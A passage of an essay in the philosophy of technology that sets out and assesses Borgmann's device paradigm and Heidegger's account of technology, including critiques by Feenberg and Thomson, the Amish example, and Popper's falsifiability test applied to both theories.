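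Borgmann considers the objection that devices seem to hide their machinery only because people have learned too little science and engineering. He replies that nobody can maintain or repair a paper napkin or a disposable pen, and that the circuits in a microcomputer are too small and dense to mend even for someone who fully understands them. He notes that people in the 1980s praised computers for being "friendly", and takes this as a sign of how wide the gap had grown between the function, which anyone could use, and the machinery, which almost nobody understood. He includes many professional programmers among those who didn't understand it. Better education would help, but people's knowledge would remain purely mental because they couldn't work on the machinery with their hands. They would also learn nothing from the machinery about the person who made it or the region it came from.

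The other objection is that people deal with machinery all day at work. Borgmann answers that labour has changed to fit the device paradigm, so people do not generally become familiar with the machinery by working with it.

These replies are convincing for the napkin and the microchip, but less so for everything in between. Someone who restores old cars at weekends knows the machinery first-hand and probably belongs to a club of other restorers. For them the car is close to being a thing, while for most drivers it is a device. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borgmann came to describe the difference between things and devices as a continuum, with clear cases at either end and "intricate and interesting intermediates" between them. If so, whether an object is a device depends partly on how people engage with it.

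### The wheelwright's shop

Borgmann's stove example is a composite picture of a household, but he also gives a detailed historical case. George Sturt was the last in a line of English wheelwrights, and his memoir *The Wheelwright's Shop* (1923) describes the trade shortly before it disappeared.

Sturt's shop made wagons, ploughs and dung-carts for the farms around it. The soil of a particular farm, the slope of a hill, the strength of the horses and the temper of the customer all determined how a vehicle was built, often to a sixteenth of an inch. In the woods, Sturt looked for trees that had already grown into the curve of a shaft or a rail. He built wagons to last a lifetime, repaired them when they broke, and charged the traditional price instead of working out his costs. For Borgmann, this is what it means for a thing to have a world. Someone who understood one of Sturt's wagons well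 enough could have learned from it about the hills and people nearby.

The First World War hastened the end of this way of working. Sturt resented contractors for felling timber at the wrong time of year. He had to bring machines into the shop and take on a partner who could supervise them. Wages rose until a workman earned more than Sturt had once made as the owner. The work also became "less interesting to the workman, although far more sure in its results". Men Sturt had regarded as friends became machine "hands", and a class division now separated him from them.

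Sturt's remark about surer but duller work expressed the core of the device paradigm sixty years before Borgmann published it, and Sturt had no theory to defend. But he had owned the business and was looking back on its loss. Borgmann accepts his statement that "kindly feeling" tied employer and workman together, and even says that this world had different groups but no opposed classes. The workmen might have described it differently, and one memoir cannot show how typical the shop was.

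### Two burgers

Things and devices differ in more than age. Feenberg's contrast between a family dinner and fast food changes the food, the company and the place all at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a cleaner comparison between two burgers. A homemade burger is a thing. Fast food is a device, and the Big Mac is the commodity it delivers.

A home cook knows what went into a burger, because they bought the meat, shaped it and watched the pan. A drive-through burger comes out of a window with no sign of where the beef and bread came from or how anyone prepared them. Eating was once the end of a long process, from planting or slaughter to the table, which most people understood because they took part in some of it. A burger available anywhere at any time no longer needs a meal around it, so it easily becomes a snack.

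Borgmann calls this kind of detachment moral commodification, and distinguishes it from economic commodification, which is bringing something into the market for sale. Vegetables at a farmers' market are economically but not morally commodified, because they are for sale but still close to the land and to the people who grew them. A Big Mac is commodified in both senses. A free school lunch that arrives frozen from a distant factory is morally commodified even though it is not sold to the children who eat it, because it is as detached from its origins as the Big Mac.

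In a note, Borgmann contrasts this with Marx's account of commodities. Marx thought the harm began when workers' labour became something to trade, which capitalists could then acquire and use against them. Borgmann agrees that modern society has damaged something traditional, but he thinks the damage lies in the splitting of life into machinery and commodity. Changing who owns the machinery would therefore not be enough to repair it, because a publicly owned kitchen could produce the same burger.

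The home-made burger also mixes thing and device. The meat probably came in plastic from a supermarket, and the cook turned a knob to light the gas. Borgmann can reasonably say that the meal is nearer to the thing end of the continuum, but then the contrast is a matter of degree even in an example chosen to make it clear.

### Good and bad burdens

Borgmann does not oppose devices. He is grateful to technology for removing bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, but he says that other burdens are good, such as cooking a meal to share with friends. *Prime time* (Wood, 2003), an interview with him, includes more examples of good burdens, such as writing letters, reading poetry aloud and going for a walk after dinner.

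In the interview Borgmann also suggests a way to tell the two apart. The burden in a good burden is mostly the effort of getting started, and it disappears once people are past that threshold. They may be reluctant to start cooking, but they get up from the table glad that they did. Television has a low threshold and so, he thinks, a low reward. He acknowledges that some dinners are a chore from start to finish.

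This test works well for walks and letters but poorly for the stove. People's reluctance to chop wood in January was more than a threshold, and they had to do the work whether or not it ever became enjoyable. Whether a burden is good also depends on how much else a person has to do. Cooking may be a good burden on a free evening but a bad one after a second shift.

Borgmann dates the change from lifting bad burdens to lifting good ones to around 1950. In the constructive phase, which began around 1850, technology relieved hunger, illness and confinement. In the later phase, which he calls degenerative or "commodious", it increasingly served convenience. Clean water is an achievement of the constructive phase, and flavoured water in portable plastic bottles belongs to the later one. He calls this change the ironical turn in technology. People hoped that freedom from toil would let them live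 more richly, but the devices that freed them also filled their free time with easy consumption. He uses "affluence" for the possession of ever more commodities and "wealth" for a life full of the activities he thinks worth having.

Borgmann told Wood that people did not resist the later phase partly because they could not see it begin, so there was no moment at which it made sense to say "this far but no further". He also blamed the belief that the economy needs ever more production and consumption, and the liberal principle that individuals should judge for themselves what a good life is. He saw a good deal of truth in the principle, but thought it made it hard to discuss culture as something people share.

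However, the period in which a device spread does not determine whether it is good or bad. Furnaces spread during the constructive phase, and Borgmann lists their warmth among the "wonderful things" that people would not want to lose. Yet the furnace is also his main example of what devices take away, and the wheelwright's shop declined during the same beneficial century. In his view, every device replaces some engagement, and the loss is often well worth it. The exchange becomes a problem when people keep making it after the serious burdens have gone.

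### Focal things and practices

Borgmann's alternative to a life of consumption depends on what he calls focal things. *Focus* is Latin for hearth, and a focal thing gives a life a centre as a hearth gave one to a house. In Wood's interview, he says a focal thing has a commanding presence, engages a person's body and mind, and engages them with others. The committed activity around it is a focal practice. A guitar is a focal thing, and learning to play it is a focal practice that also brings the player into a tradition of music and a community of musicians. He says the same of a trout stream and fly fishing, and of a meal and its preparation.

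Commitment matters because people do not always feel like doing these things. A family that ate together only when everyone was in the mood would soon stop. Borgmann wants people to decide in advance and, if possible, with somebody else, since two people who are each too weak to keep it up alone can rely on each other.

Borgmann insists that focal practices matter because they put people in contact with something real, such as the people at the table or the mountain under one's feet, and not because they produce a feeling. They often involve tedium and discomfort. If the point of dinner were the contentment people feel afterwards, contentment would be a commodity and dinner an old-fashioned machinery for producing it. People would then have no reason to go on cooking if a pill could produce the same contentment at once and without washing-up. When people do mistake a practice for a sensation,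 Borgmann argues, somebody develops a device to sell them the sensation, as with pornography. He later used similar reasoning against the idea that a perfect simulation could replace a run in the mountains.

This argument explains why focal practices resist the device paradigm. A device can take over a task only if people can say what they want from the task without mentioning how they get it. Someone who wants to be warm can say so without mentioning how, but someone who wants to have cooked for their friends cannot. The argument does not show that people are right to want things like having cooked for their friends. Someone who believes that a life is as good as it feels would take the pill, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several critics find Borgmann paternalistic for holding that this person is mistaken.

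Verbeek (2002), in *Devices of Engagement*, argues that Borgmann uses "engagement" in two senses: the exertion people lose when a furnace replaces a stove, and the meaning he wants them to recover in focal practices. People exerted themselves at the stove because they needed heat, but they seek meaning for its own sake. People "do not run to move", as Verbeek puts it, so a device that offers an easier way to cover the distance does not threaten running directly. On this account, devices spare people effort and endanger meaningful activity only indirectly, through a habit of consumption that leaves less room for it.

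Verbeek is right that the two senses are different, which is easy to miss with the hearth because it involved both. But Borgmann can use this difference. When heat came from one stove, a family gathered around it to keep warm, without having to decide to gather. Once a shared activity is no longer necessary, it lasts only as long as people choose to keep it up. This indirect threat may be all Borgmann needs, and it explains why he puts so much weight on commitment. But it is a weaker claim than that devices destroy meaning, and it depends on what people do with the time they save.

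Borgmann (2002), in *Response to My Readers*, accepts much of Verbeek's case. He points out that he had already allowed for technological products that support engagement, which he calls instruments. Skis are modern products, but they do not deliver skiing the way a stereo delivers music, because the skier still has to deal with the slope and the snow. He says that devices disengage people chiefly in consumption and after the ironical turn.

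Running, one of Borgmann's favourite examples, raises another difficulty. Achterhuis (2002), a devoted runner, was delighted to find running treated in a work of philosophy. But in *Borgmann, Technology and the Good Life? and the Empirical Turn for Philosophy*, he agrees with his colleague Pieter Tijmes that it is a solitary activity and so an unlikely source of solidarity. Running meets Borgmann's requirement of engaging body and mind far better than his requirement of engaging people with one another.

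### Explaining by pattern

Borgmann calls his method paradigmatic explanation. He describes one clear case, the stove and the furnace, in enough detail to bring out its structure, and then shows the same structure in other cases. This explains changes that looked unrelated, such as quartz watches and frozen dinners, as instances of one pattern, rather than deriving them from laws. Scientists can often explain an event by deriving it from laws and the conditions at the time. For example, a pipe burst because water expands when it freezes and the temperature had dropped below zero. But no known law implies that a society with furnaces will go on to invent fast food.

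Doctors can describe a syndrome before they know its cause, saying which symptoms occur together and what to expect next. The device paradigm likewise leads us to expect that the next television will have less visible machinery and a better picture. But the pattern does not explain why people accepted one device and rejected another. Borgmann has to explain that separately, by appeal to the hope of liberation and the demands of the economy.

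Borgmann has two reasons for thinking that case-by-case judgements miss the pattern. One resembles Feenberg's point about the burger. People who ask whether a furnace or a stove is the better source of heat have already assumed that heat is the point, so they leave the other goods that the stove provided out of the comparison.

The other reason is that small effects add up. Borgmann told Wood that if two or three hours of television come into a person's day, something else has to go, such as visiting friends or telling stories. No single programme is responsible, and watching one on any particular evening may be a sensible choice. Borgmann says that 90 per cent of households watch television after dinner, and doubts that each decided this was the best use of its time. He suggests that draining work, easy food and very attractive programmes together induce them to watch.

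An economist who carefully assessed devices case by case could include some of these side effects, such as the hours that television takes from other things. The combined effects of many devices would be harder to include, since the furnace, the microwave oven and the television may each do little harm to family dinners alone but a great deal together. Borgmann's argument is strong against anyone who assesses devices separately and assumes that the results can be added up. It doesn't count against assessing whole ways of living, which is the sort of inquiry he recommended.

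Critics have often answered the theory with counterexamples. Larry Hickman, a pragmatist philosopher, points out that television informs and educates as well as entertains, so its function depends on context. Borgmann replies that a few exceptions cannot defeat a claim about a social pattern. He imagines a Dutch visitor who criticises how little the United States gives in foreign aid. If Borgmann answered that three of his own acquaintances send regular cheques to Oxfam, the visitor would have no reason to change his mind. Borgmann adds that much analytic philosophy treats a claim as a balloon that one pinprick will burst, whereas a claim about a culture is more like a log that takes several wedges to split.

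Borgmann is right that a claim about what usually happens can survive some exceptions, so three cheques cannot refute a pattern in a whole society. But his own examples, a stove and a wheelwright's shop, cannot establish one either. He accepts this, and says that the importance of engaging devices depends on how often people actually use them in an engaging way.

### What Borgmann takes from Heidegger and what he changes

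Borgmann shares Heidegger's view that technology is more than a collection of machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition of it as the "characteristic way in which contemporary man takes up with reality", which is close to what Heidegger meant by a way of revealing. He also agrees that modern technology is a break from earlier tools, not just an improvement on them. His commodities resemble standing reserve because both are available whenever someone wants them. His use of "thing" also resembles Heidegger's. Feenberg describes the things that Heidegger thought technology was replacing as gathering places for people's many engagements with being. Borgmann says that the stove gathered a family's work and leisure, but he adds concrete details such as who carried the wood.

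In a note, Borgmann credits Heidegger with a careful account of means and ends in older craft, but objects that he never points out that modern technology separates them. Borgmann suggests that Heidegger missed this because he was too concerned with showing that technology as a whole is not a means. The separation helps explain why the instrumental theory of technology is so appealing. People who own a furnace that they never see or think about will naturally regard it as only a means to warmth.

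Everyday cases also let Borgmann make distinctions that Heidegger did not. Feenberg complains that Heidegger's account was so abstract that it could not distinguish electricity from atom bombs, because both were expressions of the same enframing. Borgmann can say that a vaccine removes a bad burden, that a ski supports engagement and that a television set usually doesn't. His reasons may be open to dispute, but they apply to some cases and not others.

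Borgmann also replaces Heidegger's destining with a historical period. The pattern he describes starts with the Industrial Revolution, does a great deal of good for about a century and then goes wrong for reasons that historians can investigate. His dates are rough, and historical research might require him to revise them, which it could not do for the date of a destining.

People can change a pattern that they made through their own choices. Borgmann told Wood that technological life is a "self-imposed regimen". He thought that people have little real freedom in the daily decision whether to turn the television on, and much more in the occasional decisions about how to arrange their homes and what to commit themselves to. His proposals for reform start from those occasional decisions, but they are hard to reconcile with his statement in the same interview that most people cannot refuse what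 technology offers. Hickman was suspicious of such language from a writer who denied being a determinist.

Achterhuis counts Borgmann among the American philosophers who made an "empirical turn" towards actual technologies, but judges that he stayed more faithful to Heidegger's generation than Feenberg or Don Ihde did. Borgmann kept the ambition to describe technological culture as a whole. But because he moved the discussion from the history of Being to everyday settings such as the kitchen, he has to say which activities make a life good, which Heidegger could avoid doing. People who would rather watch television than go fly fishing therefore have a specific claim to dispute.

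## Do Heidegger and Borgmann leave people any power to change course?

Feenberg writes that technology "rigidifies into destiny" in Heidegger's thought, and Hickman suspects Borgmann of a determinism that Borgmann denied. The charge against Heidegger and Borgmann is fatalism, the view that people cannot change the outcome. A pessimist expects a bad outcome but may think that people could prevent it. The two views are easy to confuse in a gloomy writer, but the modernization theorists after 1945 came close to fatalism about technical progress and were cheerful about it.

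### The Memorial Address

Heidegger sounded most like a fatalist in his Memorial Address, given on 30 October 1955 in his home town of Messkirch at a celebration of the composer Conradin Kreutzer. He said that nature was becoming a "gigantic gasoline station" for industry, and that no individual, no commission of statesmen and scientists and no conference of business leaders "can brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age". He argued that technology would advance faster and faster and that nobody could ever stop it, because people had not made the forces at work in it and those forces had long since moved beyond their will.

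Heidegger means that people did not make the way of revealing behind machines. His reason would be false if it were about the machines themselves, which people do make. But it doesn't follow that people can do nothing about this way of revealing, since nobody made the Rhine and engineers still dammed it.

In the same address, Heidegger says that people will succeed in taming atomic energy, so he thought they had some power over particular technologies, but that nobody decides where all of them together are leading. Germany's later history with nuclear power tests this view. In 2011 a government commission recommended giving it up, and the last reactors closed in 2023. That looks very like a commission braking the atomic age. Heidegger could reply that Germans still expected the grid to supply as much electricity as they wanted, only from other sources, and so still treated nature as a filling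 station. That is a fair reply, but it makes his claim much narrower than his audience probably took it to be.

Heidegger then asks whether people are "defenseless" victims of technology, and answers that they would be only if they gave up meditative thinking. He contrasts this with calculative thinking, which starts from given conditions and works out how to get a definite result, with or without numbers. Meditative thinking asks what the whole undertaking means. That July, eighteen Nobel Prize winners had declared at Lake Constance that science was a road to a happier life. Heidegger complained that they had not asked what had enabled science to release such energies. He considered both kinds of thinking necessary, but feared that people would come to practise only the calculative kind.

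People who keep meditative thinking alive can take up releasement (*Gelassenheit*), which Heidegger describes as saying yes to using devices and, at the same time, no to letting them dominate and "lay waste" human nature. He thinks people can't avoid using devices but should be able to let go of them at any time. He also thinks it would be foolish to attack technology blindly, and he expects a person's relation to it to become simple and relaxed. Releasement belongs together with what he calls openness to the mystery, which is attentiveness to a meaning in technology that people did not put there and do not yet understand.

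So in 1955 Heidegger did think people could affect how far devices take hold of them, though the devices would keep coming. His remedy is also rather private. An employee who could calmly put the telephone down still has to answer it if the job requires, and Heidegger discusses that calm without addressing the demands of the job.

### "Only a god can save us"

In September 1966, Heidegger gave an interview to two journalists from *Der Spiegel*. He agreed to talk about his political past on condition that they publish nothing until after his death, and the interview appeared on 31 May 1976, five days after he died. Feenberg takes its most famous sentence, "Only a god can save us", as a sign of despair.

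An essay published by Autonomies (2025) restores the context of Heidegger's remark about a god. He had just been speaking of technology's domination of the planet, which nothing seemed able to govern. He thought that philosophy, poetry, religion, the arts and politics had lost their power to guide Western peoples, and that none of them could *immediately* change the state of the world. Right after the remark, he adds that people must prepare. On this reading, he was not prophesying a supernatural rescue. Thomson understands the god as a cultural event that would realign people's values all at once, and asks whether the May 1968 uprising in France did not seem for a time to be such an event.

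This makes the sentence less strange, but it doesn't give people much more power, because they can prepare for such an event but can't bring it about. But Thomson's example suggests that Heidegger underrated people's power. Students and striking workers made May 1968 happen, though nobody could have planned it and it didn't have the effects they had hoped for.

### The choices inside the machine

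Feenberg's case against Heidegger goes back to his teacher Marcuse, who accused Heidegger of a "hopeless heteronomism", meaning that he had lost faith in people's ability to govern themselves by reason and to choose the ends of their lives as well as the means. As Thomson reports, Feenberg restates this in Marx's terms and calls Heidegger a technological fetishist. Fetishism in this sense means mistaking a relation between people for a relation between things. For example, if managers win a dispute with workers over how to organise a factory, the machines themselves may seem to require that arrangement some years later.

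Feenberg explains why people forget such choices. Once designers settle on a design, the values behind it are no longer visible in the product, and later users see only a machine that works. His example is the contest between text commands and graphic displays on personal computers. Text suited the first users, who were mostly programmers, but graphic displays better suited the wider public that followed. Soon nobody could tell from looking at a computer that there had been a contest. Feenberg thinks Heidegger shared this illusion because he did not view technology from within. Thomson concedes that Heidegger had little experience of technology, as he owned no television and wrote more than a hundred book-length manuscripts by hand.

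Feenberg also confronts Heidegger with a dilemma. If enframing is only an attitude, people could have a free relation to technology while leaving every power station as it is. Feenberg calls this idealistic in the bad sense, and thinks that a generation of environmental action has refuted it. Heidegger's defenders answer that enframing takes material form in power stations, as medieval religion did in cathedrals. But then a critique of enframing ought to help people tell better machines from worse ones. Heidegger's remarks about storing up nature's energy seem to favour technologies that do not challenge nature, but he never develops this into a standard. He also rejects a return to older methods and describes no modern alternative, so Feenberg concludes that only a change of attitude remains.

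The first half of this dilemma is harder to defend than Feenberg suggests, because people with a different attitude may build different things. A farmer who no longer sees land simply as a supply of grain will probably buy different machinery. Heidegger could therefore say that new designs would follow from a new understanding. But he mistrusts anyone who sets out to bring this about, because he sees the will to master technology as part of the problem. In his essay on Heidegger and Marcuse, Feenberg agrees that people can't recreate lost meaning by an effort of will. But he thinks they can change how they make things, and he points to medicine as a model. Doctors use a great deal of science to help a body heal, and the body's own health limits what they may do to it.

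### Destiny, fate and releasement

Thomson replies that Feenberg has confused destiny with fate. Enframing came about in history, so it can end, and Heidegger hoped for an "other beginning" in which people would no longer treat everything as a resource. Thomson quotes Hubert Dreyfus, an American interpreter of Heidegger, who accepts that this understanding has been building up since Plato but says "we are not stuck with it". Dreyfus calls it "our current cultural clearing", meaning the way things happen to make sense to people now.

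This is a good answer to the charge that Heidegger thought enframing was permanent. It does not yet answer the charge of fatalism, because something can be temporary and still be beyond people's control, like a drought. Thomson also needs to show that what people do has some effect on whether enframing lasts.

He looks to releasement for this, and objects that Feenberg at one point translates the word as "resignation and passivity". Elsewhere, Feenberg credits Heidegger with seeing that all making includes an active "letting-be", a connection to meanings that people can release but not manufacture. Heidegger's texts support both the active and the passive reading. In the Memorial Address, he says that releasement never happens of itself and flourishes only through "persistent, courageous thinking". But in a dialogue he wrote down in 1944 and 1945, a scientist asks what he is to do, and a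 teacher answers that they are to do nothing but wait. One speaker suggests that a higher kind of acting may be hidden in releasement, and the teacher adds that this acting is no activity.

Other scholars find something practical in these ideas. Schürmann, in *Heidegger and the Mystical Tradition*, relates Heidegger's meditative thinking to the medieval mystic Meister Eckhart, whose path to releasement he describes as a practical transformation of existence. Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*, finds a positive alternative to modern technology in what Heidegger calls dwelling, which lets people encounter their own essence and live in the light of it. Releasement is therefore more than passivity, but these are changes in how a person lives, and a person could make them without changing technology such as the dam on the Rhine.

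### The Amish

Thomson's best evidence that releasement can also change how people use devices comes from the Amish, Christian communities in North America that limit their use of modern technology. He relies on a 1999 *Wired* article by Howard Rheingold, which quotes Donald Kraybill's research on Amish culture. Some Amish people leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls will not interrupt their time together. Heidegger had advised people to let devices into their daily lives but also leave them outside, and Thomson remarks that the Amish take this literally.

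The Amish live with a new device, sometimes for years, before deciding whether it will build solidarity or pull people apart. On this basis, they have accepted high-tech electric barbecues and refused cars.

The Amish act on technology as well as on their relation to it, since a community without cars has different distances and probably closer neighbours. Their example also counts against the idea that a device must spread through every society that can get it. Feenberg contrasts this with Lauriston Sharp's account of an Aboriginal community in Australia, where only adult men owned stone axes and lent them to women and children according to custom. When missionaries gave steel axes to anyone who helped at the mission, the community's hierarchy, trade and view of the cosmos broke down. The women may have had less reason than the men to mourn the hierarchy. But nobody in the community had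 decided to let the steel axes in, whereas the Amish decide which technologies to accept.

Heidegger doesn't explain how a community could come to decide in this way. His test is whether users could let a device go, not whether it builds solidarity. Thomson admits in a note that the test needs refining, because people who can't let go of a pacemaker are none the worse for it. The shared word *Gelassenheit* also has different meanings. German mystics used it for letting the world go and giving oneself to God, while a speaker in Heidegger's dialogue denies that it means giving up self-will in favour of the divine will. An Amish community has a common faith and a way of making decisions that bind its members. Heidegger had a low opinion of democracy but proposed nothing to replace it.

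The Amish also choose among devices that other people have designed, and manufacturers don't change what they do in response. Their example shows that a small, unified group can control the technology it uses, but it is little evidence of whether a country or an industry could do the same.

Thomson has a fair point against Feenberg. He finds that Feenberg wavers between the confidence of 1968, when progress was to be whatever people wanted it to be, and a more modest view that people cannot steer technology directly but can recognise and support democratic changes when these occur. The modest view is not far from Heidegger's hope that people could foster the saving power in little things. Still, Feenberg's modest proposals go further than Heidegger did, because they give citizens something to do together, such as pressing for a different design.

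### Borgmann's reforms at home

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borgmann thought that modern technology works by consent and complicity. People may dislike the way things are, but they go along with it. He also recognised "hard constraints", which force people to rely on cars, buy unhealthy food and use digital devices. He thought people should prune devices back so that technology would keep its original promise, but he did not want to abolish them and doubted that anyone could.

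Borgmann starts with the home. His Churchill Principle holds that people shape their surroundings, which then shape their lives. He thinks it matters morally whether a household has a television, and whether the set stands in the middle of the living room or out of the way. This fits his view that people have more freedom in occasional decisions than in daily ones, since a family that has moved the set does not have to resist it again every evening. People will still need what he calls fortitude, which he regards as the modern descendant of courage, because most people today face few dangers but are constantly tempted to do what is easy.

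Almost anyone can rearrange a room, which already separates Borgmann from a fatalist. But doing so won't loosen hard constraints, such as how far people live from a job or a greengrocer, so he needs public reforms too.

### Celebration and the craft economy

Borgmann wants people to talk publicly about the things and activities they think give life a centre. He calls this deictic discourse, from the Greek for showing. He thinks liberals and conservatives both avoid the subject. Liberals claim to leave the question of the good life open but promote a life of consumption, while conservatives have a definite view of the good life but support economic policies that undermine it.

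He also wants governments to support communal celebration, loosely on the model of the premodern European village, with its feast days for both rich and poor. He thinks public life began to decline in the nineteenth century, when cities were building magnificent railway stations, department stores and libraries, because the people who filled these buildings had become silent and distracted. He proposes that cities restore historic buildings, open up waterfronts and trails, and pay for sports fields and jazz festivals. He thinks voluntary associations are too fragile to keep celebration going alone, and governments already favour some events through bylaws and tax advantages.

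Borgmann is right that a government can't be neutral about such things, because a city that builds a car park instead of a square has favoured one over the other. But this argument does not settle what the city should favour. It also works less well for his most controversial proposal, in *Power Failure* (2003), that governments should fund and endorse religious celebrations. He defends this partly by arguing that most Americans identify with some religion, which makes religion their deepest source of shared orientation. However, they do not all identify with the same one. People who dislike tennis can ignore a public court, but a government that endorses worship tells some citizens that they are outsiders.

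Few of Borgmann's other proposals are utopian, and they show that he thought governments could act. A city council could vote to build a trail, for example. Whether a trail would draw people away from their screens is an empirical question.

Borgmann's two-sector economy would be harder to achieve. Sturt's commitment to his craft did not keep machines out of his wheelwright's shop, which suggests that the craft sector would need protection. Someone would have to pay for that protection, through prices or taxes, and voters used to cheap goods would have to agree to it.

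### What users did to the networks

Borgmann would leave the design of most devices to the engineers. When he lists "design" among the modern virtues, he means taking responsibility for the built environment, such as rooms and cities. Feenberg objects that Borgmann's critique is so broad that it offers no criteria for designing technology better, and he uses the history of computer networks to argue against him.

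Engineers built the French Teletel network and the Internet to distribute data. Users soon began to send each other messages instead, and Teletel became what Feenberg calls "the world's first and largest electronic singles bar". Later designs took this use into account, until it became normal to think of a computer as a means of communication. In 1995 Feenberg studied an online group for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a paralysing and fatal illness. About 500 patients and carers read the exchanges. The participants wrote frankly about dependency and sexual desire, perhaps more frankly than they would have face to face, and presented a list of their priorities to the national society for the disease. Borgmann, by contrast, thought that people who meet through a network become disposable experiences for one another.

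The patients are a serious counterexample to Borgmann's account of online contact, because they were very ill and many could not easily have met in any other way. The history of the networks also shows that users can change what a technology is for against its designers' intentions. But the users of Teletel never deliberated about what the network should become. It changed because many people wanted to talk to each other. Feenberg's best example therefore doesn't show citizens deciding on technology together, which is what he wants.

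### Highway bridges and feasts

Borgmann wants to limit devices so that focal things have room. Dreyfus and Spinosa (1997), in *Highway bridges and feasts*, think that Heidegger lets people go further and affirm technological things alongside simple ones. On their reading, both thinkers fear that technology could destroy people's capacity to open up new worlds, as well as damage the environment and communal ties. Both also think that people can prevent this by looking after the practices that go with simple things, such as family meals and footbridges.

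Heidegger's own work offers some support for this. Thomson points to a passage in which Heidegger treats a huge motorway interchange as a "thing", something that can put people in touch with the meanings of the world it belongs to. The example is unexpected because Heidegger spoke so warmly of the old wooden bridge over the Rhine. Dreyfus and Spinosa (2003), in *Further Reflections on Heidegger, Technology, and the Everyday*, explain that the real danger for Heidegger is a totalizing style of practices that drives out all the others. If so, a driver can admire the interchange without harm as long as other ways of dealing with things survive.

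Borgmann could accept part of this, since he had already allowed that skis and other modern products can support engagement. But he judges a device by what it requires of its user. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that the Internet or virtual reality could ever be focal, because people there are never bodily present to one another. Heidegger, as Dreyfus and Spinosa read him, is concerned instead with what else the person still does. On that reading, people are much freer to enjoy the technology they have, and less reform is needed.

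It also assumes that the feasts will go on beside the motorways. Borgmann's point about the hours television displaces counts against this. If he was right, a determined household might manage both while most households gradually gave up the simpler practices. Dreyfus and Spinosa are probably right that Heidegger's theory permits this combination, but it may be hard to keep up.

### Fatalists or pessimists?

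Heidegger was a fatalist about the advance of technology as a whole. He said in 1955 that nobody could stop or direct it, and neither Thomson nor Dreyfus gives a reason to read that statement otherwise. He was not a fatalist about individuals, because he thought that how people think partly determines whether they fall into bondage to their devices. He was also less bleak than Feenberg claims about whether enframing will end. In the Memorial Address, he compares meditative thinking to a farmer waiting to see whether the seed will come up. The farmer cannot make it grow, but will have no crop without sowing. This view is pessimistic about human power but leaves some hope, and it offers almost no guidance to a government deciding about a particular dam.

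Borgmann was a pessimist but not a fatalist. He thought things had gone wrong for reasons people could understand, and he proposed remedies they could vote for. His remark that most people cannot refuse what technology offers is the weak point in this position. If he meant it strictly, his reforms would fail, since they need the support of the same people. It makes more sense as a description of individuals who face hard constraints alone, which they might loosen by acting together. He also wrote that the typical human condition today inspires not outrage but the regret people feel "when something beautiful is being defaced by neglect", which implies that people could have looked after it.

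## Can either theory be shown to be wrong?

Events can show that a pessimist was wrong, but it is less clear what event could show that Heidegger or Borgmann was. Critics complain that a theory like theirs can be made to fit whatever happens. Discussions of this complaint usually start with Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher who asked what separates science from theories that only resemble it. He answered that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could contradict it.

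### Popper's criterion

As a young man in Vienna, Popper helped the psychologist Alfred Adler with his social work among working-class children. Adler explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. In *Science*, Popper (1957) recalls describing to him a 1919 case that did not seem to fit this theory. Adler explained it easily, although he had never seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper answered that with this new case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

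Popper illustrates the problem with a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. A Freudian can explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. Popper could think of no behaviour that either school would fail to explain. He came to see this as the theories' weakness, though their admirers considered it their great strength.

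Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun attracts light, so that stars close to the sun should look slightly further from it than they normally do. Astronomers can check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and again at night. If Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition had found no shift, the theory would have been in serious trouble. Popper concluded that a good theory rules certain events out, and that the more it rules out, the better it is. He also held that some theories are more testable than others.

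Popper did not claim that untestable theories are meaningless or false. In *Science as Falsification*, another extract from the same lecture, he says that much of what Freud and Adler wrote is probably important, and that nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths. But he adds that nobody can claim that observations support an untestable theory. Support comes only from tests that the theory could have failed, so people must agree beforehand which observations would count against it.

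Popper also did not think that scientists should abandon a theory at the first sign of trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* separates the logic of falsification from its practice. Logically, one perpetual motion machine would refute the law of the conservation of energy, but in practice scientists who heard of such a machine would suspect a measurement error. Popper accepted that scientists often keep a theory that conflicts with some of the evidence until they have a better one.

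Neither Heidegger nor Borgmann claimed to be doing natural science, so failing Popper's falsifiability criterion would not embarrass them. But both argue from examples, and a reader needs to know for each claim, even within the same book, whether the examples are evidence or only illustrations.

### Three readings of one sentence

Heidegger says the Rhine is now a supplier of water power. This could mean that the people who run the power station plan the river's flow around the demand for electricity, which anyone could check by spending a week in the control room. It could also mean that nobody treated rivers this way before modern times, which is a question for historians. Or it could mean that the river can no longer appear to anyone as anything except a resource, and it is hard to say who could check that.

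The two theories contain claims of all three kinds. Enframing is mainly a claim about the conditions under which anything shows up at all. Heidegger makes a historical claim when he calls modern technology completely different from the older handwork, and so does Borgmann when he dates the device paradigm from the Industrial Revolution. Heidegger makes few claims about patterns in daily life, but most of Borgmann's theory consists of them, including his account of what happened after the furnace replaced the stove.

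### The Rhine as scenery

Heidegger allows that the Rhine may still be a river in a landscape, but "in no other way" than as scenery for tour groups to inspect. Tour groups do visit the Rhine, and the claim may fit many of the visitors. But "in no other way" covers everyone, including an angler or a widow who scatters her husband's ashes from the bank. A determined Heideggerian could say that the angler buys a licence from an office that manages the stock of fish, and that the widow chose a spot that travel brochures had taught her to find beautiful. Such answers are as easy to give as Adler's diagnosis of a child he had never met, which makes the claim hard to refute.

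People who oppose the power station are not counterexamples either. Heidegger writes in the same lecture that a person answers the call of unconcealment "even when he contradicts it", so on his account a protester who chains herself to a dam is still responding to the way things show up in her age. The difficulty is clearest with Heidegger's forester, who to all appearances walks the forest path just as his grandfather did, yet belongs to the standing reserve when his grandfather did not. If the two men behave alike, no record of how foresters behave could confirm or refute what Heidegger says about them. Records of who buys the timber could, but that would make it a claim about the lumber industry.

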